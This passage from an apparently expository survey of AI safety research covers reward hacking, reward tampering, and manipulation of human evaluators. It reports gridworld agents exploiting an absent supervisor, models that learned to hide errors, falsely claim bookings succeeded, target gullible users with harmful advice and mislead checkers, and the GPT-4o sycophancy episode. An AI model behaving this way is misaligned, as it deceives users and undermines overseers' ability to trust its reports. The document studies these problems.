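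In the "absent supervisor" world, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for each step. The short route crosses a square that costs another 30 points, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The hidden function always subtracts the 30 points. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the totals as 41 for the long route and 47 for the short one without the penalty, which leads to these averages:

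| Policy | Average reward | Average performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |
| Take the short route only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the short route | 32 | 17 |

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. In another environment, the agent waters tomatoes and gets reward for each plant that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, a delusion box that makes every plant look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket.

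One objection is that these tests are unfair, because the agent can't know that the bucket is a cheat rather than an ingenious sprinkler. Leike and colleagues replied that designers will make similar mistakes in real systems, and that they want agents to follow the spirit of an objective. They added that an agent has a reason to overcome most other difficulties, such as a change in conditions after training or a hostile opponent, because doing so earns more reward, but it has no such reason to correct a faulty reward function.

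A coin toss decides whether the supervisor in this world is present, so the agent can exploit her absence but can't deceive, threaten or persuade her. Leike and colleagues left out scalable oversight and reward learning because they found these problems harder to express as gridworlds, but they mentioned a toy problem by Armstrong in which the supervisor sees only part of the grid and the agent can block the view.

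Çağatan and Zhao later ran language models in the same worlds. In the absent supervisor world, GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 28.1 and a performance of 13.4. This gap of about 15 points is poor evidence of deception, because the last two policies in the table both produce a gap of 15. The models also took the short route whether or not the supervisor was present, and their instructions did not describe the rewards. In the tomato world, GPT-5-mini's reward was 13.3 and its performance 3.4. Training smaller models directly on the reward widened such gaps.

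Gallego had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write rules for itself after each round of attempts. In a boat race, the model scored 20 on a hidden function with fixed instructions, but a median of −10 over three runs when it revised its rules using only the visible reward. Gallego describes this as reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model was not hacking it successfully. Adding a one-bit warning after each dangerous step restored the hidden score to 20. The warnings came from a program that had access to the hidden function and that no agent in the experiment could mislead.

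### Accidents outside the laboratory

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real failures, all from before 2020. They did not re-examine reward hacking, and none of their cases involves a machine that gained by misleading someone. They object that the categories focus on what a developer controls, such as the reward function, while real accidents usually also involve failures by organisations and users.

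In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. The case resembles the absent supervisor problem, although Uber's managers already had a way to monitor operators and rarely used it. American investigators blamed an inadequate safety culture. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but had come to rely on it too much. The theorists had asked whether a machine would have a reason to weaken human oversight, but the Tesla driver's attention lapsed even though the car had no incentive to cause this.

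Raji and Dobbe also objected to defining an accident by what the designer intended. A company may build exactly what it intended and still harm other people, so they wanted those people to have a say in the safety requirements. The early models of value learning usually have one teacher, and only that teacher's preferences count. The woman in Tempe had no part in training Uber's car, and a car that had perfectly learned its engineers' preferences would have protected her only as far as the engineers cared about pedestrians.

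## Can a learner's target be placed beyond its influence?

Several remedies for manipulation, including cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), assume that a machine can discover what a teacher wants but cannot change it. Under that assumption, the office robot gains nothing by trying to change its supervisor's mind.

On the opposing view, the machine's behaviour partly creates the preferences it is supposed to learn. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw evidence for this from psychology and economics. People favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even if the probabilities are the same. They also often value an option more highly after choosing it. Likewise, a supervisor may have no settled opinion about clutter until the robot asks, and how it asks may influence the opinion she forms.

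### Learning that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, by Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, uses the example of a child who does not know whether to value becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer. In this simplified example, every outcome scores 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor reward function, so a child who wants a high score would prefer the answer "banker".

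The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function $R$ after any complete history $h$. The process is uninfluenceable if

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Each $\mu$ is a possible environment, which includes the answer that each parent would give. The designers' rule $P(R\mid\mu)$ gives the probability that each reward function is right in that environment. The agent's actions can affect what it finds out about the environment, but not which environment it is in, so it learns about values just as it learns about facts.

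Unriggability is a weaker condition. It requires that the average reward function the agent expects to end up with,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

be the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and after any part of the history. This is essentially Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, applied to the average reward function instead of to the probability of each candidate. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable. The child's beliefs about its parents determine which conditions its learning meets.

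| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

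In the second row, the child cannot make "banker" more likely, but its choice of parent still determines the answer whenever the parents disagree. The stronger, conditional equality that Armstrong proposed in 2015 rules this out because, given that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's expected belief depends on whom it asks.

In the third row, the child chooses its own values by choosing whom to ask. Suppose asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

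| Action | Worth by the banker's function | Worth by the doctor's function | Function the child adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's |

The child scores each action by the reward function it will hold afterwards. Asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 1, so the child asks the mother, even though both functions rate that choice 1 point lower than asking the father. The paper proves that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes this kind of sacrifice. If the process is riggable, there is always a relabelling of the reward functions that leads the agent to make one.

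Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. The paper describes a chess-playing agent that will play white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails. Its reward function is supposed to favour the side it plays, but before the toss the agent can make it favour the opponent instead. With or without this switch, there is a 50 per cent chance that the reward function will favour white, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

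Such a process can also become riggable when the learner does nothing more than gain true information. *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, an online post, describes a learner that finds one of its parents' diaries. If the learner discovers from the diary that its father would say "doctor", asking him is worth 1, while asking the mother is still worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, the learner would have found out as much about the mother's answer as about the father's, and would have had no reason to prefer asking one of them.

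### Learning the wrong fact

An uninfluenceable process ensures that the agent learns about something it cannot control, but that thing may not be what people want. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post explaining the 2020 paper, illustrates this with two guards, one who tells the truth and one who lies. An agent that immediately asks one of them at random and accepts the answer is learning a fact about the world, even though it may adopt the wrong values. Another agent first works out which guard is truthful and accepts an answer only when it is certain. This second process is riggable, even though it seems more careful. If the agent expects an inconvenient answer, it can avoid becoming certain or take control of the truthful guard first.

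A commenter on the post raised a more serious objection. Suppose an agent is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile as much as possible. Nothing it does can change this goal, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but it has a strong reason to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to the machine Hibbard proposed in 2001. Uninfluenceable learning removes the incentive to change which reward function the agent learns, but if that function refers to people's smiles or opinions, the agent can still gain by changing those.

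The 2020 paper also shows how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, using an envelope much like Bostrom's. The agent must follow what someone would have written in the envelope if the agent had never been switched on, so it gains nothing by writing its own note.

The paper tests this remedy in a small grid where the learner can walk to either parent, to some money worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The "counterfactual" agent follows the answer it would have received if it had gone straight to the mother, and that answer is defined as correct in the test. The ordinary agent follows the first answer it actually hears.

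| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent expects | Ordinary agent really earns | Counterfactual agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but walks over to hear it, because her answer counts only once it is heard. In the second, it avoids both parents, stays undecided and takes the money, much like Armstrong's agent in Cake or Death. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer.

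The counterfactual agent does better because its designers have already decided whose answer counts and under what conditions. According to the paper, a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide many things in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

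### Tracing the paths from action to reward

In work on reward tampering published in 2019 and revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues looked for designs that give an agent no reason to interfere with its reward. They drew causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it pursues, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what.

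In these diagrams, an agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. If every path from the variable to a reward passes through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to get better information. The diagrams can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another.

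Everitt and colleagues distinguished two kinds of tampering. An agent tampers with its reward function if it rewrites the program that calculates its reward or corrupts the feedback that trains that program. It tampers with the inputs if it leaves the program alone but feeds it false information.

Their example of the first kind is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's program initially rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the program by stepping on certain tiles.

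| Design | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Maximise whatever reward the program gives | Makes the program reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judge the future by the present program, and plan for the effects of later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judge the future by the present program, and plan as if it will never change | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
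| Treat the user's wishes as a hidden fact, as in CIRL | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Follow the program that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Works out what the user would have corrected, then collects diamonds |

The second design protects its reward function from accidents and its own tampering, but also from changes by the user. The third gives up this protection and lets the user make corrections, much like Armstrong's indifferent agent.

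These results depend on several assumptions. Both designs that use the present program require it to be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent might change its program to convince others that it will cooperate. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on which program is installed. The second design also requires that the program reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might change its program just to learn something from the user's reaction.

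The two designs in the last rows of the table need similar assumptions but have different weaknesses. An agent that treats the user's wishes as a hidden fact relies on its designers to specify how those wishes produce the data it sees, including data it has tampered with. An agent that follows a hypothetical program can learn more of this by itself, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both designs give the agent an incentive to seek more information, and Everitt and colleagues warned that such an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The earlier online post *learning desiderata* treats the desire to learn, unbiased learning and safe learning as three separate requirements, so an agent that interrogated its user could meet the first two and still fail the third.

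The example of input tampering is an agent that can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. Everitt and colleagues analysed two solutions that go back to the early theorists. Dewey's utility function over whole histories could in principle detect the pictures, but it is hard to write. Hibbard's approach rewards the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. It works if the agent doesn't tamper with its own model, if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and if the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done.

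Opryshko and colleagues turned the idea of judging changes by present values into a working method. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, their agent predicts how its training would go with and without that experience. It scores both futures by its current estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, the agent performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited flaws in the reward they were given.

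The method needs initial data free of cheating, because otherwise the agent cannot tell cheating from progress. In the version of rocks and diamonds used here, the agent had already learned to prefer diamonds, so its starting values were right. If those values had been wrong, the same check might have rejected the experience that would have corrected them.

In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, no arrow leads from the agent's actions to what the user really wants. If an agent can change what its user wants by talking to her, designers have to add that arrow. If the agent is also trying to satisfy her real wishes, the arrow completes a path from its actions to its reward, and the diagram can no longer rule out an incentive to persuade her.

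### When the person changes

Carroll and colleagues built that arrow into their model, which they called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. At each step, the machine's action $a_t$ affects both the state of the world $s_t$ and the person's state of mind $\theta_t$:

$$\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t).$$

Each state of mind has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so an event can be good according to one and bad according to another. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. For example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later asks it to ignore that instruction and order some. The assistant could satisfy her completely by soothing her worries about her health, but the earlier Alice would have found this horrifying.

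Carroll and colleagues defined influence against a baseline, natural reward evolution, which is how a person's reward function would change if the machine always did nothing. A machine influences the person if its policy changes the probabilities of the paths the reward function could take from that baseline. A robot has not influenced a supervisor if it merely lets them come to like clutter and they would have done so anyway. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

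Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The most obvious scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment. In their example, the first conspiracy theory Bob sees scores −100, but it changes his mind, and each later one scores 100, so the total is positive by the third step. Scoring everything by his final preferences is worse, because converting him then gives a positive total immediately. They likened this objective to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a language model's answers after reading them and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

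A machine that scores outcomes by Bob's initial preferences, as Hibbard's 2012 agent does, would not try to change them. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine starts, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will try to revive it. Retraining the machine on his latest preferences may not help, because by then he may ask for more of them.

This objective can even cause people to lose the preferences it is meant to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant that scores the future by this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it, and each further step is worth −10 by his new preferences. The assistant keeps encouraging him because he would have approved when its goal was set.

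| Objective | Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Pays for making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or make the person miserable for their sake |
| Natural-shift reward | Those the person would have had without the machine | Gives up on improving them, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
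| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with only natural changes allowed | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and can still gain from influence that works at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits nothing but inaction |

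Looking only one step ahead would stop the machine from converting Bob, because the first conspiracy theory is worth −100. It would not stop a recommender system from showing clickbait, which people enjoy at first and only later come to distrust the system for. With a longer horizon, the machine could account for that loss of trust, but it would also have time to benefit from slower kinds of influence.

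Two of the eight objectives come close to avoiding both unwanted influence and frozen values. Constrained real-time reward lets people change only as they would have without the machine. In most of the examples, though, only doing nothing meets this condition. The condition also rules out a tutor or therapist whose purpose is to change people for the better.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable, allows influence if the policy scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. An office robot could mend a leaking window, since its supervisor would want that whether she came to like order or clutter, but it might have to leave her papers alone. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the machine would often do nothing. Carroll and colleagues had made the same criticism themselves, and suggested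 that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

Designers can put a target beyond a machine's influence by tying it to the past, to a hypothetical or to a hidden fact, but to do so they must decide which preferences count. Carroll and colleagues reached their results while assuming that the machine knew every reward function and exactly how each action would change it, so better learning would not remove the difficulty. Their model leaves out people's explicit opinions about how their own preferences should change, which might help.

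### Which changes are legitimate

Kanwal and Tran give such opinions a central role. They want a machine to improve a person's estimated well-being within limits on how it may change that person. One limit is on conflict between the person's immediate wants and deeper values, and another is on how much the person, looking back with their final preferences, would reject what happened. The second limit would not stop a robot that had persuaded its supervisor to like clutter, because she would look back with approval. The proposal therefore also needs its limits on how far a machine may shift someone's preferences and beliefs. It is only a sketch, so designers would still have to measure all of this and decide how much change to allow.

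The cause of a change in someone's moral judgments may matter more than its size. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose judgments shift as they answer a series of questions. A system should follow their later answers if they are forming clearer preferences, but perhaps not if they have stopped considering all the information. The paper concludes that designers need to understand the mechanism behind the shift before they can decide which answers to use. A learner that receives only the answers lacks this information.

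*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one person to a population, whose values also change between generations and after conditions suddenly shift. A system that faithfully reflects today's values could fail to follow a change that nobody would call manipulation.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

Even if a person's preferences never change, a machine can gain by controlling what she sees. Lang and colleagues studied RLHF in this situation. The usual theory assumes that the evaluator sees everything and prefers the better of two outcomes with a probability that depends on the difference in value. In their version, she sees only an observation $\vec o$ of what happened, $\vec s$, and judges it by its expected value given her beliefs $B$:

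$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s'}B(\vec s'\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s').$$

$G$ is how valuable each possible course of events really is to her. Ordinary training treats her judgments as if they measured $G$, so it produces a system that maximises how good events look to her.

In their example of the assistant that can hide error messages, suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a failure she can see −4, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0; all these numbers are invented. If she sees no message, she thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure and that it never tried, so she values silence at −3, the average of −6 and 0.

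| Plan | Real value | Value as she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show any errors | 1 | 1 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Do not try | 0 | −3 |

The assistant therefore does better by hiding errors, unless the evaluator thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that silence means a hidden failure. But too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, the evaluator doubts that a silent installation succeeded, so the assistant produces long logs that she would rather not read.

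Lang and colleagues called the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They proved that, when each state always produces the same observation, such training can go wrong at its optimum only in these two ways. Compared with a truly best policy that does not look best to the evaluator, a policy that only looks best makes her overestimate its results more, wastes effort to stop her underestimating them, or does both.

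Lang and colleagues also tested a correction that uses the evaluator's known beliefs. They tried it with a simulated evaluator in four cases where ordinary training failed. The correction led to the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck.

The correction can fail even with unlimited data. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors. Her choices therefore reveal only the average value she gives to these two kinds of success. A learner could conclude that she is delighted when the assistant hides errors, and her feedback would not contradict this. The learner cannot change her preferences, but it also cannot work out what they are.

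More feedback of the same kind would not supply the missing information. Lang and colleagues suggested combining partial evaluations, which take fewer resources, with some complete ones. They also suggested letting the evaluator ask the machine about what she could not see. This requires a reliable way to find out what the machine believes, which they described as an unsolved problem.

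## Do trained systems manipulate the people who train them?

A trained system is a neural network shaped by many small adjustments, and it may not choose its actions the way the ideal agents in the proofs do. Sceptics of the reward-maximiser argument point out that training uses reward to change a network, which is different from giving it a desire for reward.

In policy-gradient learning, a common family of training methods, the network takes an action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives a reward $r$. The training program then changes the network's settings $\theta$ by

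$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network takes that action, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the settings to make the action more likely, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. Reward appears only as a multiplier, so a large reward makes the network more likely to repeat what it did, but the formula does not require the network to represent reward.

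Suppose the supervisor presses a button whenever the office robot files a paper. At each press, the robot's network is processing papers and cabinets, so the update strengthens the computations that lead from seeing a paper to filing it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press the button itself. If training has made it care about filed papers, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing and the robot would file fewer papers. Dewey's agent declines to rewrite its utility function for much the same reason.

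Sceptics doubt that training for high reward must eventually produce systems that seek reward. They argue that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as filing papers. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet few people make this their main aim. Theorems guaranteeing that a learner will find the best policy do not settle the matter, because they assume that it tries every action. The sceptics accept that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but they doubt that trained systems resemble it.

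This is a good argument against assuming that every trained system is a reward maximiser. It is weaker for systems that search through possible actions for the highest predicted reward, and for language models, which are trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already reasons about what a grader wants, reinforcement learning can strengthen that reasoning, just as it can strengthen any other reasoning.

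The argument also offers teachers little protection, because the formula strengthens tricks as readily as good work. A robot that happens to leave the mess where the supervisor can't see it gets a nine, and becomes more likely to leave it there again. It doesn't have to want a nine or know that she exists. The evidence is therefore easier to judge if we separate four things that people often call manipulation:

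| What happens | Example in the office |
|---|---|
| Errors that please raters | The robot agrees with the supervisor's mistaken idea of where a file belongs |
| Learned deception | The robot hides the mess because hiding it has earned high scores |
| Planned influence on training | The robot works out how she scores it and acts to control the scores or what it will learn from them |
| Lasting change in what people value | She comes to like clutter, and still likes it after the robot has gone |

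### Errors that please raters

Researchers have observed the first of these many times. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic in which matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and the models trained to imitate their judgments sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

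Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training turns such a preference into behaviour. Designers usually reward a model for high-scoring answers while penalising it for moving too far from the model they started with. If $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the ideal result of this training is

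$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards reward and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that a model initially endorses a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time and corrects it otherwise, and that raters' preferences give endorsement a reward of 1 and correction a reward of 0. Without assuming anything about the model's goals, we can calculate that it will endorse the belief 40 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 1, 65 per cent if $\beta$ is 2, and 83 per cent if $\beta$ is 3.

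When the pressure is weak, sycophancy rises if agreeing gets a higher average reward than correcting. Strong pressure can reverse this because it gives a few very high rewards much more weight. Suppose corrections always get a reward of 1, while one endorsement in ten gets 4 and the rest get 0. Endorsements average only 0.4, so weak pressure makes them rarer. But with $\beta$ equal to 1, the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ is about 6.4 for an endorsement and 2.7 for a correction, so training makes endorsements more common, the opposite of what a developer who checked only the average reward would expect.

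Shapira and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the penalty is 1, and the model goes back to endorsing false beliefs 20 per cent of the time. The method requires a way to recognise false beliefs in users' messages, and it does not reduce the original 20 per cent.

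That starting level may be the larger part of the problem. Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at every major stage of their training. Sycophancy was typically well established after the models had learned from large collections of text and examples of good answers, before they learned from people's preferences. Zehr concluded that preference training is probably not the main cause. Earlier results conflict. One study found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later test of OpenAI's models of that kind did not reproduce it. Zehr's finding is compatible with the formula, which multiplies the starting model's share of agreement and so cannot create agreement where there was none.

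*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared patterns of activity inside a sycophantic model and found that its ordinary state was closer to avoiding conflict than to seeking approval. This fits the sceptics' view that a model can learn to please people without aiming at their approval. However, avoiding conflict and seeking approval can produce the same words, and even strong language models struggle to distinguish the two motives from the text alone.

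The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

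The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's assessment was early and covered several changes at once, so it does not show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. The trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the training had also rewarded. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release.

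Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from those the company wanted for it, since sycophancy is against OpenAI's own specification for its models. The model's behaviour clearly departed from what OpenAI wanted, but nothing in the company's account suggests that the model was trying to influence its ratings. According to that account, it learned to give people answers they liked.

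### Learned deception

An early example of learned deception came from the research that made training on human judgments practical. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A second network learned to predict these choices by giving every moment of a clip a reward $\hat r$, so that the probability of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 was

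$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\sum\hat r_1}}{e^{\sum\hat r_1}+e^{\sum\hat r_2}}.$$

If the first clip's total is higher by 1, for example, the formula gives it a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The agent then trained on the predicted rewards. People judged less than 1 per cent of what the agent did, and about an hour of one person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

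Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting new judgments throughout training stopped agents from exploiting mistakes in the network that predicted people's choices. But new judgments cannot correct people's own mistakes, and here people wrongly thought the robot had grasped the object. The robot could have learned the trick by chance, without any model of the camera or the person watching.

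Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes language models better at misleading people. In one task, a model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The researchers hired 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each. They paid the checkers more for correct judgments.

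They trained the question-answering model in two ways, using a different reward for each. One reward came from a network that imitated people judging arguments of this kind, and the other from a network trained on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train such a network, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because they had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

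| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people approved of the models' work more often, although it was hardly more accurate. When the models were trained with the specialised reward, the evaluators' judgements were less accurate than chance. The evaluators were not simply less careful with the trained models' work, since they used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than they had before the models were trained.

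The trained question-answering model cited invented statistics that people found convincing, and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The original model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and its faulty programs could pass every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests and the original model's program passed 58 per cent, but only the original model's program failed the student's first test.

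Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were really correct. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests the reward caused the problem, not the learning algorithm.

The models had learned ways of being convincing that fooled people who had not supplied the rewards. The study used models with about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than current ones, and asked people for a simple verdict under a time limit. It does not show that the models knew which answers were wrong, because a model that produces fluent arguments for whatever answer it picks would mislead people just as effectively.

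This behaviour was also hard to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a method that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own models.

### Choosing whom to deceive

A model can also learn to treat people differently according to how they are likely to rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

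In one setting, a user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that only the assistant could see. The user tended to give a thumbs-down when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that hides error messages, but here a network learned the behaviour from ratings.

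In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. At first, every user rated encouragement highly, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. The researchers then limited this response to 2 per cent of users, whom they described in background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

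A simple calculation shows why so small a group can matter. Suppose encouragement earns a reward of 1 from the vulnerable 2 per cent and 0 from everyone else, while good advice earns the reverse. Advising everybody well earns 0.98 on average, and encouraging everybody earns 0.02. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards earns 1. The extra 0.02 is small, but the chatbot gives up nothing to get it. The effect persisted when the researchers left out the description of users as gullible and the chatbot had to rely on other differences.

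Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to discourage people from booking instead, which is harder to detect. General tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after the harmful training, and adding safety training improved the scores without solving the problem.

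Williams and colleagues also let a model trained in the therapy setting write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it often seemed willing to deceive users for the users' own benefit. It rarely stated an explicitly harmful motive. This reasoning could be evidence of strategy, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. Williams and colleagues thought training had distorted the reasoning to justify whatever earned reward.

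No real person took part, so the study shows what training can do when raters reward harmful advice, but it doesn't show how common such raters are. It appeared about five months before OpenAI withdrew a model it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings.

### Planned influence on training

The robot hand and the booking assistant could have learned their tricks by trial and error. A system that plans to influence its training must also act on beliefs about how people or programs will score it. It is hard to test whether a system does this, because a model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to satisfy its grader behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

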